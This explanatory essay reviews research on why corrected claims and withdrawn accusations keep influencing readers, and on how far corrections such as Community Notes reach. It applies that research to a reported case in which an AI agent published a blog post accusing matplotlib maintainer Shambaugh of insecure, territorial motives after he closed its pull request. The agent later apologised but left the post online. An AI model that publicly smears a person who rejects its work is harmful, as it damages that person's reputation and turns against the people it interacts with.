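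Half the participants learned this about each reporter just before reading his statement. The other half learned it only after reading the statement and answering questions about how they understood the events. Everyone then spent 45 minutes on other tasks before rating how much they agreed with statements that blamed the company.

The reporters' reliability mattered only to participants who knew about it before they read the statements. In that group, a credible accuser strengthened the accusation's lasting influence about as much as a credible corrector weakened it. Participants who found out afterwards showed neither effect, although they too knew well before the final ratings. If the lasting influence arose only when people searched their memories, reliability should have mattered to this group as well. The result suggests that they formed a picture of the events while reading and didn't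 go back to revise it. Hey and colleagues accept that the late group may have forgotten which reporter was reliable, though they think this unlikely.

Among people who knew about the reporters in advance, the understanding they formed before the correction also predicted their final ratings, even after accounting for the understanding they formed afterward. The correction seems to have given them a second version of events without erasing the first.

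An accuser whose reliability people didn't yet know persuaded them about as well as the credible journalist did. If the same is true of blogs, a reader who knew nothing about MJ Rathbun may have given the post the benefit of the doubt. Learning about the agent's combative personality file a week later would then have made little difference. However, the dead fish case is very different from a quarrel over code, and many readers knew from the start that the post's author was an AI.

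### Readers who doubt the correction

Some people keep believing a claim because they don't trust the correction. O'Rear and Radvansky found that readers don't always believe retractions and that the original claim has more influence on those who don't. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* also lists readers' willingness to accept a retraction as one factor in how much a corrected claim continues to influence them.

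Doubting a correction can be reasonable. Suppose that, before the correction, a reader is 90% sure that the closet contained paint (odds of 9 to 1). The reader thinks a report of an empty closet is ten times as likely if the closet was empty as if it wasn't. The report cuts the odds to 0.9 to 1, or 47%. Another reader, who never saw the first report, starts at 20% (odds of 0.25 to 1). The same report cuts that reader's odds to 0.025 to 1, or about 2%. The readers end up 45 percentage points apart, and neither has made a mistake, because they had different evidence.

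The calculation treats the two police messages as conflicting reports. If the second message shows that the first was an error, the 90% reader should discard the first report and end up at about 2% as well. The fire story doesn't explain how the mistake happened, so readers have to guess which case applies, and it is hard to say how much of the effect in these experiments is faulty reasoning. Economists have avoided this problem by using tasks where the right answer can be calculated. People still responded too little to retractions, apparently because retractions are harder to process than new information.

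Corrected claims still substantially influence readers who rate the retraction as highly credible, so doubt about the retraction doesn't fully explain the effect. Such doubt probably matters more in a public quarrel than in the laboratory, though. Readers had only Shambaugh's word about his own motives, and a neutral reader had some reason to discount it.

These explanations are compatible, since the same claim may keep influencing different readers for different reasons. A reader who wanted to know why Shambaugh closed the pull request needs an explanation, one who has forgotten his reply needs a reminder, and one who distrusts him needs to hear the correction from someone else.

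### How large is the effect?

Published estimates range from very large to almost nothing, mostly because they measure different things. Suppose people rate from 0 to 100 how likely it is that paint caused the fire. Those who never read about the paint average 20, those who read the claim average 70, and those who read the claim and its correction average 30. A researcher who compares corrected with uncorrected readers will report that the correction had a large effect, lowering belief by 40 points. One who compares corrected readers with people who never saw the claim will report that the claim had a small effect, leaving belief 10 points higher.

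Two meta-analyses measured how much corrections lower belief, and Chan and Albarracín (2025) give both results in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. Chan and colleagues (2017) found that people who had read a correction believed the claim less than people who had read only the claim, by 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations. With an effect that size, a random person from the correction group would believe the claim less than a random person from the other group about 80% of the time. Walter and Murphy (2018) found a smaller effect, a correlation of 0.35, which is equivalent to about 0.75 standard deviations and lowers that figure to 70%.

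Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction*, measured how much false claims still influenced people after being corrected. Across 32 studies with 6,527 people, the correlation was -0.05, where the minus sign means that corrections fell slightly short of undoing the claim's effect. By the same calculation as before, there is about a 53% chance that a corrected person would believe the claim more than someone who had never encountered it. If no influence remained, the chance would be 50%. The result was barely statistically significant.

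An effect of -0.05 means that, on average, corrections removed nearly all of the claim's influence. That is much more encouraging than the warehouse fire study, where a bare correction made little difference.

The choice of story explains some of the contrast. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* compared the fire with a story about a van crash. Among people who read a plain correction, 65% of those given the fire story acknowledged the correction but still referred to the withdrawn claim at least once, compared with 22% of those given the van crash. Across the versions of the van story, 65% to 77% of people remembered the correction and never referred to the claim. The effect might have seemed much less impressive if Johnson and Seifert had chosen a van crash.

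An average across many stories therefore can't predict what will happen with a particular one. Corrections may also be weaker outside the laboratory. *The Small Effect of Short User Corrections on Misinformation in Brazil, India, and the United Kingdom* (2025) reports small effects from brief replies by other social media users, and little evidence that a link to a fact-check helped. *Did he or didn't he?* reports mixed evidence on whether corrected accusations about a person's character have any lasting influence.

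### Which corrections work better?

Walter and Tukachinsky also compared studies to see when corrections worked best. Corrections were less effective if the claim came from a credible source, if people had encountered it several times before the correction, or if time had passed between the claim and the correction. They were more effective when they were coherent, fitted the audience's view of the world, and came from the source of the original claim. The studies also differed in other ways, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than an experiment that changes one thing at a time. Hey and colleagues' experiment supports the finding about credible sources, at least when people know in advance who is credible.

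Most of these conditions worked against Shambaugh. His full reply came more than a day after the attack, and people who followed the discussion could have seen the accusation several times by then. Readers who thought projects should judge code on its merits had to accept an explanation that didn't fit that view. But an unknown AI agent has little authority on a stranger's state of mind, which should have made its claims easier to correct.

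The finding about the original source suggests that a retraction from the agent would have worked better than anything Shambaugh could write, probably because people usually have nothing to gain by withdrawing their own accusation, while the person they accused benefits from a correction. The agent apologised on the pull request but left the post online, so people who read only the blog saw an accusation that its author still appeared to stand by. A retraction from software also may not carry as much weight as one from a person, because an agent isn't embarrassed by retracting and readers may suspect that the operator ordered it.

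A claim can keep much of its influence even after its original source retracts it. In the warehouse story, Lucas passed on the report about the paint and later withdrew it himself, but the students still used it almost as often as if he had never withdrawn it.

### The dispute over corrections about science

Chan and Albarracín (2023), in *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, combined 205 results from 74 reports with 60,861 participants and concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, "not successful". The average debunking effect was 0.19 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Chan and Albarracín later found mistakes in how they had coded some results. The corrected average was 0.11, still not reliably different from zero.

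Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, reanalysed the corrected data and found that the average combined a positive score for how far corrections had lowered belief with a negative score for how much of the claim's influence remained. In the earlier example, where corrected readers averaged 30, the two scores would be +40 and -10, with an average of +15. If corrected readers had averaged 45, halfway between 20 and 70, the scores would be +25 and -25. The average would then be zero, although the correction had removed half of the claim's influence.

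Simmons compares this to a dieter who hopes to lose ten pounds and loses five. Nobody would average the five pounds lost with the five not lost and conclude that the diet had no effect.

When the two effects were analysed separately, corrections lowered belief by 0.48 standard deviations, and the corrected claims' remaining influence was 0.39 standard deviations. Neither figure is plausibly due to chance. The overall average was above zero largely because the data contained more measurements of lowered belief than of remaining influence. A different mix of studies would have changed that average even if every correction had worked just as well.

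Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) made the same objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, published in the same journal as the meta-analysis. They also examined papers that cited the meta-analysis and judged that 35% had used it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect on false claims about science.

In their reply, Chan and Albarracín denied suggesting that corrections had no effect. They had used "debunking" to mean disproving a misconception, not just weakening it, and a score of zero meant that a correction had removed half of the claim's influence. Using a different statistical model, they estimated that corrections lowered belief by 0.39 standard deviations. They also reread the 52 citing papers that Butler and colleagues had examined and found that 6, not 18, claimed that corrections were ineffective.

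The meta-analysis combined measurements of correction and of continued influence for two main reasons. Only 28% of the experiments had made both, so combining them kept more studies available for its main purpose, learning what makes corrections more or less successful. There were also signs that people who study corrections were leaving failed ones unpublished, and that people who study continued influence were leaving cases where little influence remained unpublished. Combining the two sets of results made the overall pattern look more balanced.

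Simmons and Butler and colleagues have the better argument about the headline result. Most people who read that attempts to debunk a claim were "not successful" will think that belief didn't fall, but in the data it did. Chan and Albarracín's point about unpublished results still matters, though. Combining two sets of results with opposite biases may make the average less biased, but the average doesn't tell us how far corrections lower belief. If Chan and Albarracín are right about the missing studies, the published experiments probably overstate both how far corrections lower belief and how much belief remains afterward.

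The disagreement is more about what counts as success than about what corrections do. Albarracín and Briony Swire-Thompson, one of Butler's co-authors, both helped write a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), which came out two weeks after the exchange appeared online.

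Simmons also objects more broadly to averages from meta-analyses, both encouraging and discouraging. He thinks they mean very little because meta-analyses mix good studies with bad ones and combine experiments on different questions. He tells readers not to cite even his own separate figures and to read the individual studies instead.

The individual studies suggest that corrections usually reduce belief in a false claim but seldom eliminate it. In Hey and colleagues' experiment, the retraction lowered agreement with the accusation on all nine questions about how people understood the events, but their earlier understanding still affected some people's final ratings. Connor Desai and Reimers found that a bare correction clearly reduced references to the paint in two of their four experiments, but some references remained in all four. Johnson and Seifert's students kept mentioning the paint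 even when they had another explanation for the fire. The remaining belief varies so much between stories that nobody could estimate from these experiments how much belief in the agent's accusation remained after Shambaugh's reply.

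## Do withdrawn accusations still damage a person's reputation?

Most experiments on corrected claims concern events such as fires and crashes, but the agent's post was about a person. Readers use a claim like that to judge what someone is like, and that judgement may be easier or harder to revise than an explanation of a fire. In studies so far, people who learn that an accusation against a stranger was false usually come to regard the stranger about as favourably as if they had never heard it, but some of the damage tends to remain when the target is a politician.

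### Accusations against strangers

Ecker and Rodricks (2020), in *Do False Allegations Persist?*, gave people a list of things that a fictitious university student had done. Most were neutral, such as playing tennis. Some participants also read that he had slapped his girlfriend during an argument, and some of those later read a retraction. The retracted accusation did not affect how people rated his character or how they expected him to behave. This held even when his name suggested a cultural background that people stereotypically associate with domestic violence.

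The slap may have been easy to discard because nothing else on the list depended on it. In the warehouse story, by contrast, the paint and gas explained the smoke and explosions. Amy Mickelberg and colleagues therefore ran four experiments, published in 2024, in which another statement supported the accusation. For example, participants read that a man called John had had an affair with his best friend's wife, and that someone had spotted the two of them in a hotel lobby. The retraction still appeared to work completely. But it came after the accusation, and these participants rated John repeatedly as they read, which tends to give the latest information more weight.

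Mickelberg and colleagues tried again in *Did he or didn't he?*, this time collecting ratings only at the end. Each of three experiments had about 300 American participants, who read 27 statements about John. One group read an accusation, a second read the accusation and a flat denial ("John did NOT..."), and a third read something harmless. The table shows how much less the first two groups liked John than the third did, on a scale from 1 to 7.

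| Accusation | Supporting statement | Without retraction | With retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had an affair with his best friend's wife | He and his wife saw a marriage therapist | 0.74 lower | 0.15 lower |
| Kicked his dog hard in the head | He went to the vet about the dog's head injury | 1.51 lower | 0.31 lower |
| Cut down his neighbours' tree | He now enjoys a clear view of the river | 0.69 lower | 0.08 higher |

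Mickelberg and colleagues called the evidence mixed because only the dog story left damage too large to put down to chance. But in both of the first two rows, the retraction removed about 80% of the damage. What remained was easier to detect in the dog story because the accusation had initially done twice as much harm. With about 100 people in each group, an experiment will usually miss a difference of 0.15 points, and detecting it reliably would take roughly 400 in each. The tree story doesn't fit the pattern, since no damage remained. Still, Mickelberg and colleagues acknowledge that a very small lasting effect could explain their results.

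They also suggest that people may see cruelty as more revealing of character than other misconduct. If so, the accusation against Shambaugh may do less lasting damage, since calling a maintainer insecure is a much milder charge than saying he kicked a dog.

*Does Exonerating an Accused Researcher Restore the Researcher's Credibility?* (Greitemeyer and Sagioglou, 2015) examines an accusation about a person's professional conduct. In its second study, 358 people read about a fictitious psychologist. Some read that he was accused of reporting inconclusive data and that his university's ethics committee wanted one of his articles retracted. On a scale from -5 to +5, people who later learned that the accusation was false rated him 0.38 before the news and 2.47 after it. The final rating was 2.27 among people who read about the same article without any accusation, and 0.27 among people who read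 the accusation but never learned that he was innocent.

The exoneration therefore restored his reputation completely, which Greitemeyer and Sagioglou had not expected. They suggest that participants may have found the exoneration credible and the original charge vague. They also point out that most participants were not academics, who know about the pressure to publish and could more easily have thought of reasons for misconduct. By the same logic, developers who have dealt with high-handed maintainers might find it harder than others to drop the agent's accusation. The study's design may also have encouraged participants to show that they had changed their minds, because they answered the same three questions before and after the news.

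### Accusations against politicians

People can keep a lower opinion of someone even after they stop believing the claim that lowered it. In *Belief Echoes*, Thorson (2016) named this effect and found it in three experiments, even when the correction came immediately after the claim. In one experiment, people read that a fictional candidate had accepted donations from a convicted felon. According to Mickelberg and colleagues' summary, those who also read a correction still thought less of the candidate than people who had never read the claim, but only if the candidate belonged to the opposing party.

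Thorson's earlier dissertation, also called *Belief Echoes* (2013), describes two ways a corrected accusation can still damage a candidate's reputation. In an affective echo, the accusation provokes a stronger gut reaction than the correction does, so some dislike remains. In a cognitive echo, the reader accepts that the claim is false but reasons that other bad things about the candidate are more likely to be true. Affective echoes occurred regardless of the candidate's party, but cognitive echoes were more common when the false claim suited the reader's politics.

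A withdrawn accusation can still damage a person's reputation when party loyalty isn't involved. *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates* (Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with 437 and 517 Americans in the main analyses. Each participant read mock social media posts about 27 fictional candidates and rated how warmly they felt towards them. The posts gave few clues about party. They accused nine candidates of misconduct such as bribery or sexual harassment and then cleared them, accused another nine without clearing them, and accused the other nine of nothing. The corrections were better than most accused people can expect, because they appeared to come from a reputable news organisation and explained how the false story had arisen.

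Participants still rated the cleared candidates lower than the ones nobody had accused. Assuming that the differences between people follow a bell curve, the reported effect sizes imply that about 70% of people did so immediately after reading, compared with the 50% we would expect if the accusation had no remaining effect. The share fell to about 61% after 20 to 30 minutes and was about the same two days later.

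Participants also gave lower ratings to candidates whose posts they later identified correctly, so forgetting the correction doesn't explain the lower ratings. But memory may become a bigger problem with time, because after two days people remembered accusations better than harmless posts on the same topics, while corrections had no such advantage.

The effect was somewhat weaker among people who knew more about how social media works, and somewhat stronger among those who said they trusted their intuition. Many people who followed the matplotlib dispute were developers, who probably know a lot about online platforms, but the link between such knowledge and the effect was so weak that knowing more would have protected them little.

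### Why do the results differ?

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the experiments' designs. Cohen and colleagues had every participant rate nine cleared candidates and nine who had never been accused, so they could compare each person's ratings of the two groups. Mickelberg and colleagues had every participant rate one man, once, so they had to compare ratings from different people. The first method can detect a small effect that the second will usually miss. If this explanation is right, a withdrawn accusation leaves a little damage in both cases, and the findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest.

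The reading tasks also differed. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people who have to keep track of many candidates have less attention left to revise their opinion of each one. Someone who saw Shambaugh's name while scrolling through the news was in a similar position, whereas a developer who read the whole GitHub discussion was more like the people who read 27 statements about John.

Alternatively, people's stated opinions may recover while their less deliberate reactions don't. Ecker and Rodricks found tentative signs that the retracted accusation still affected how people rated the student's face, although it no longer affected what they said about his character. *Can We Undo Our First Impressions?*, an article from SPSP, a society of social psychologists, describes similar results, in which people kept reacting to photographs in line with a false first impression after consciously rejecting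 it. A reader could sincerely say that they think no worse of Shambaugh and still feel a slight distaste on seeing his name. Nobody has shown how much such a reaction would matter when, say, an employer reads his job application.

It may also matter whether readers already distrust the kind of person the accusation describes. Many people suspect politicians of taking bribes, whereas John belonged to no group in particular. *Did he or didn't he?* describes another experiment in which a mistaken diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression continued to lower people's opinion of a patient after a clear retraction, perhaps because it matched a stigma they already held. The agent's title similarly presented Shambaugh as a gatekeeper. Most readers had never heard of him, but some had their own grievances against people who control open-source projects. If the politician studies are a guide, those readers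 are the most likely to go on thinking badly of him.

Readers may also think there must be some truth in a withdrawn accusation, which isn't always a mistake. Suppose a reader believes that 10% of maintainers treat contributors unfairly, and that unfair maintainers are twice as likely as fair ones to face a false accusation because they make more enemies. Learning that a maintainer was falsely accused should then raise the reader's estimate that he is unfair from 10% to about 18%. But if an agent attacks whoever closes its pull request, and fair and unfair maintainers close such requests equally often, the attack is not evidence of unfairness and the estimate should stay at 10%. Assuming some truth in an accusation makes much less sense when a program can write one in minutes than when a person has to spend time and risk their reputation to make one.

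### Facts can be corrected, but motives are harder

In all of these experiments, someone with authority could say that the accusation was false, for example that John did not kick the dog or that the psychologist's article was sound. Some claims in the agent's post can be checked in a similar way, since anyone can look up whose benchmark produced the 36% figure or whether the task was reserved for newcomers. The claim that Shambaugh felt insecure when he closed a pull request can't be refuted this way, because no document shows otherwise.

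Readers may still think badly of an accused person after the accusation is corrected. Van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, gave 263 Americans a news article about a fictional fraud, and half of them then read a correction. The correction reduced belief in the fraud more than it reduced what people had concluded about the accused person's personality and likely behaviour. A second study with 429 Dutch adults had the same result with several forms of correction. The researchers' explanation is that a correction often doesn't address those conclusions. Someone who didn't commit this particular fraud could still be dishonest.

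Van Huijstee's dissertation, *As a Matter of Fact, Facts Don’t Always Matter*, adds that explaining why a claim is false helps, but that even corrections with explanations lowered belief more than they improved attitudes. It argues that researchers who measure only belief have probably overestimated how well corrections work. In VU Amsterdam's *Misinformation leaves lasting impression even after correction* (2026), van Huijstee says that false accusations are harder to correct than false praise.

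This finding is hard to reconcile with the complete recovery of the psychologist's reputation. One difference is that people rated how trustworthy he was as a researcher, and the news that he hadn't misreported his research directly addressed that. Traits such as greed or insecurity are less directly tied to the facts, so correcting the facts has less bearing on them.

A vivid story can also keep influencing people after a correction, more than a bare opinion does. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, recruited 1,500 people to guess what share of analysts had rated each of several imaginary companies favourably. Participants first saw one analyst's opinion that a company was good or bad, sometimes with a short story. They then learned for certain that some of these opinions were about a different company. These irrelevant opinions still moved guesses by about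 1 percentage point on their own and by 4.2 points with a story. Neutral stories had no such additional effect. Roughly a third of the average additional effect came from people who said the story hadn't influenced them.

The contrast resembles the one between the dry and heated parts of the agent's post, though companies aren't people and 4.2 points is not a large shift. A reader who learns that the comparison of 36% with 25% was misleading can disregard it. The picture of a frightened man guarding "his little fiefdom" is more like one of the stories, and it may continue to affect what the reader thinks of him.

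Some accusations are implied rather than stated. Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation* describes an experiment in which some people read an explicit statement that a son was a suspect, while others read an account that only implied he was guilty. A correction had less effect on the second group. The agent's comparison of the two speedups also relies partly on implication, encouraging readers to infer that Shambaugh holds his own code to one standard and everyone else's to another. Readers who drew that conclusion may keep believing it after learning that both measurements were his.

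Corrections will probably work better against some parts of the post than others. They should work fairly well against the claims about benchmarks and about what the project lost, at least among people who read the corrections and trust whoever wrote them. They can probably only partly answer the claim that he hid comments out of panic, because the project's rule against posting a model's output gives an ordinary reason for hiding them but can't show that he was calm. The claim that he felt threatened is the most likely to last.

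Evidence can still make a claim about motive less plausible without disproving it. If Shambaugh had also turned away experienced human contributors who wanted beginners' tasks, readers would have little reason to attribute his rejection of the agent to insecurity. Records of those refusals would help him more than any statement about his feelings, but only with readers who want an explanation for what he did, not with those who simply dislike him.

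### What did the agent's apology withdraw?

An accuser can weaken a claim about someone's motive in a way no document can, by admitting to having had no grounds for it. If the agent had written that it knew nothing about Shambaugh's feelings and had made up the claim that he felt threatened, readers would have lost their only reason to believe that claim. They could also have checked the admission against the agent's log, which lists searches of his profile and code, neither of which contains evidence about how he felt.

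The apology doesn't seem to have withdrawn the accusations. Shambaugh, writing about a week after the attack, mentions an apology post but doesn't say that the agent took back any of its claims. The operator's advice to act more professionally was about manners, and nothing in the operator's statement suggests that anyone told the agent its accusations were wrong. Someone can apologise for publicly calling a person insecure and still believe it.

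The agent also stood by the personality that had produced the attack. In a later post, "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out", it called its "soul" document the best summary of what it tried to be, including "useful, honest". It said it wasn't sure whether it had written the document itself.

Accounts conflict on whether the attack stayed online, but the best evidence is that it did, at least for the first week. Shambaugh noted that the post was still up after the apology, and took this as a sign that the operator wasn't paying attention. He had good reason to check because the post was about him, and anyone could have verified his claim at the time. Reports that the agent removed something may refer to its first comment on the pull request, which it deleted and reposted.

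What happened to the post after that week is less certain. The agent's account went quiet, but that doesn't mean it was deleted. Shambaugh had asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record of the affair. Because the agent published its blog through GitHub, keeping the account may also have kept the post online. Taking the post down would not have erased all the accusations, since Shambaugh had quoted some of them in his reply.

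The meta-analysis by Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the original claim. The agent's apology did come from the source, but as far as the record shows, it did not contradict the accusation, and the agent left the accusation where people could read it without the apology. The retractions that cleared John and the psychologist contradicted the accusation directly, and everyone in the relevant group saw them, so there is little reason to expect those laboratory results to carry over to the agent's apology.

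The agent also had less to lose by apologising than a person would. Two further experiments in the *Belief Echoes* dissertation found that politicians who made false claims lost standing with the public. A politician who admits to such a claim therefore risks that standing, which makes the admission easier to believe. The agent's anonymous operator could abandon the name MJ Rathbun, and soon did so.

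The operator could easily have made the apology more useful by adding a line at the top of the attack saying that the claims about Shambaugh's motives had no basis. Everyone who later followed a link to the attack would have seen it. The operator's own statement appeared on the agent's blog, so a person was able to edit the site by then.

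## Do corrections reach those who read the first account?

A correction can only influence people who see it. In the laboratory, researchers show it to every participant assigned to receive it, but outside the laboratory, many people who read an accusation never see the reply. Reach is the share of the original account's readers who also see the correction, and a simple formula shows how much the correction's overall effect depends on it.

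Suppose N people read an account and it persuades a share p of them. A share r of those persuaded later see the correction, and it changes the minds of a share e of those who do. The number who stay persuaded is N × p × (1 − r × e).

Suppose an account persuades 3,000 of its 10,000 readers. If a correction reaches 20% of those 3,000, 600 people see it, and if half of them change their minds, 2,700 remain persuaded. Doubling the reach to 40% leaves 2,400. Doubling the correction's effectiveness also leaves 2,400, but that would take a correction that convinced everyone who saw it. If the original, half-effective correction reached everyone, 1,500 would remain persuaded. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that better wording can't make up for low reach.

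The formula is accurate only if readers who believed the account are as likely to see the correction as readers who didn't. If the correction reaches 20% of all readers but only 10% of the believers, 2,850 stay persuaded instead of 2,700.

It also assumes that the correction brings the accusation no new readers, although a reply has to mention the accusation and often links to it. Suppose Shambaugh's reply had sent another 5,000 people to the agent's blog. If 30% of them would otherwise have believed the agent and the reply persuaded half of those not to, another 750 people would believe it. The total would be 3,450, more than the 3,000 who would have believed the agent if he had said nothing, even though the share of readers who believed it would have fallen from 30% to 23%. A commenter under Shambaugh's follow-up post made a similar objection, citing the "Streisand effect", in which fighting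 publicity increases it. Whether a reply is worthwhile depends on whether the accused person cares more about the number of readers who think badly of them or the share who do.

### Do fact-checks travel as far as false stories?

A 2018 study by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral compared how true and false news spread on Twitter (now X). *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* quotes their finding that falsehood spread "significantly farther, faster, deeper, and more broadly than the truth". The difference was greatest for political news.

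Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the same data in 2021. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, explain that false stories did produce bigger chains of reposts, but that true and false chains of the same size had spread in much the same pattern. False news therefore doesn't seem to spread in a special way. People may just be somewhat more inclined to pass it on, which would be enough to produce the bigger chains.

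Neither analysis compared a false story with its own correction. True news can be surprising and entertaining, while a correction mostly interests people who already know the claim. *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics* made a closer comparison, using tweets about the 2017 French presidential election. People shared each false story 27.3 times on average and each debunking article 7.12 times, a ratio of almost four to one. The true ratio may be lower, because the count relied on a database run by the newspaper *Le Monde* and could have missed debunking articles in other newspapers.

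Even if a correction were shared as often as the first account, the same people might not see both. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) traced false narratives through an election campaign. Fact-checkers addressed fewer than half of the prominent ones, typically four days after the narrative first appeared, and fact-checks made up less than 1.2% of the conversation about the narratives. People who shared a fact-check nearly always shared it with their own political side. Many of those who saw it had probably never believed the claim, so even a widely seen fact-check could have reached few people who did.

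Private groups seem to be worse. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (2024) found 275 pieces of misinformation in group chats in India, Indonesia and Colombia. Fact-checkers had already debunked 97 of them, or 35%, but group members corrected two at most. Some members may have read a fact-check and kept quiet to avoid an argument, but a member who relied on the group for news would almost never have learned that a claim was false.

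These studies counted posts and shares rather than following individual readers, so they give no direct figure for r. They also concern politics and rumours, where people take sides. Shambaugh's dispute also had two sides, people who welcome AI-written code and people who are tired of reviewing it. If replies circulate the way fact-checks do, his would mostly have reached the people tired of reviewing it.

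### What if the correction appears on the accusation itself?

X tries to solve the problem of reach by attaching the correction to the post. Since 2021, its Community Notes system has let volunteers propose a note about a misleading post and rate one another's notes. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Everyone who sees the post after that can also see the note. People who saw the post earlier usually can't, unless they return or X tells them. (In July 2026 Elon Musk announced that X would message users about updates to notes, but Hutchinson (2026), in *X will DM users about Community Notes updates*, thought this resembled something X already did.)

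*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) examined the first four years of Community Notes, in which volunteers wrote about 1.6 million notes on about a million posts. Only 13.55% of those posts ever displayed a note, and most of the remaining notes were still waiting for enough ratings. Some of the posts won't have needed a note, so 13.55% isn't the share of false posts that X corrected. Posts with large audiences can also go without a displayed note. Volunteers wrote 90 notes on a 2023 post in which Donald Trump shared his police mugshot, and X displayed none of them.

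The notes that do appear are often late. Mohammadi and colleagues found an average delay of 26 hours. They also cite a 2024 study by Renault and colleagues, in which notes took 15 hours on average and posts had typically reached 80% of their audience by then. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports that a post's first helpful note took 65.7 hours on average, but half arrived within 15.3 hours, because a minority of very late notes raised the average.

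Slaughter and colleagues measured how displaying a note on a post affects engagement with it. From March to June 2023 they tracked 40,078 posts for which volunteers had proposed notes, and X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. They compared each of these with a weighted combination of similar posts that never displayed a note, choosing the weights so that views, likes, replies and reposts had grown in the same way before the note appeared. They used any difference after that point as their estimate of the note's effect.

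Notes cut reposts by 46.1% and views by 13.5% after they were added, but over a post's whole life, reposts fell by only 11.6% and views by 5.5%. If a 13.5% cut in later views amounts to 5.5% of all views, later views make up about 41% of the total, so about 59% came before the note.

The effect on reposts depended heavily on speed.

| Time from post to note | Fall in later reposts | Fall in all reposts |
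|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

A note that appeared in the second half of the first day reduced later sharing almost as much as an earlier one, but its total effect was half as large because more of the sharing had already happened. For posts with the latest notes, later views rose by 13.6%, which suggests that a late note can revive interest in a post people had stopped reading. The posts in each row may have differed in other ways, so the timing of the notes may not explain the whole pattern.

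Other estimates of the effect on sharing seem to conflict. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes one study that found a 61% drop in the spread of misleading posts and a later study by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement. Delay may explain the difference, since a note can halve subsequent sharing and still barely change the total if most of the sharing happened before it appeared.

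Renault and colleagues' figure and the views in Slaughter and colleagues' data imply that about 20% to 40% of a post's audience sees it after the note appears. A displayed note can reach at most that share unless earlier readers come back, and some later readers will skip it. If only 13.55% of posts display a note, average reach falls to about 3% to 5%. With the earlier assumptions (3,000 persuaded readers and a correction that changes the minds of half the people it reaches), between 2,920 and 2,960 would stay persuaded. Somewhat fewer could stay persuaded if posts with notes have larger audiences than posts without them.

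AI could make Community Notes faster. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes how X now lets AI systems propose notes while people decide which to display, and reports gains in speed and in the number of helpful notes. DiResta (2026) writes in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that six AI writers run by X now dominate the system. In a field test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), 13.07% of an AI's notes earned a helpful rating, compared with 18.02% of people's. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI, which submitted its notes later and so collected fewer ratings. It still had a higher success rate than 84.7% of individual human writers.

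Writing the note is only part of the delay, though. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median wait of 10.4 hours for someone to write the first note and another 7.2 hours for volunteers to reach a verdict. An AI that wrote its note instantly would remove only the first wait. *Better with Experience* (2026) makes the same point and reports that only 10.1% of health notes were ever rated helpful.

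The most recent checks suggest that community notes still miss most false claims. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found no note on 93.1% of the false claims it examined before the November midterm elections. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. Both checks began with claims that professionals had judged false, so they measure what the systems miss better than a count of posts where volunteers had already proposed a note.

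The agent published its attack on a blog, which has no system like X's Community Notes. If someone had shared it on X, volunteers might have agreed on a note saying that the project reserved the task for beginners. They would have had more trouble correcting the claim that Shambaugh felt threatened, because they would have had no source to cite for a stranger's feelings. Mohammadi and colleagues report that notes citing a source are more than twice as likely to be rated helpful.

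Ordinary replies are much quicker. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a study of more than 2.2 million posts in which 99.3% of misleading posts drew a debunking reply within two hours. Shambaugh's first answer was also a reply, posted on the pull request. But readers have to open the comments to find a reply, and there were none to open for those who came to the agent's blog from elsewhere.

### Shambaugh's reply

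Judging by the press, Shambaugh's blog post may well have reached more people than the attack. It spread on Hacker News, a popular forum for programmers. Schneier reposted its summary and linked to an article in *The Wall Street Journal*. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* quoted the post at length. Shambaugh appeared on Hard Fork, a technology podcast, and gave an interview to a magazine for actuaries. Much of this coverage told his side of the story and quoted the agent within it.

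A correction can be widely read and still miss most of the people who read the first account. If 10,000 people had read the agent's post on its own, and only 1,000 of them were among the 100,000 who read Shambaugh's reply, the reply reached 10% of the people it needed to correct. It may still have helped him with the other 99,000, who read his side first or both sides together and would be harder for the agent to win over later. Visitor numbers for the two blogs wouldn't show how much their audiences overlapped. The comments that sided with the agent suggest that some readers had missed the reply, or had read it and disagreed.

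His reply came more than a day after the attack, which would be late for a note on X. But it came before the press coverage, so his account was probably already available when most people first heard of the dispute.

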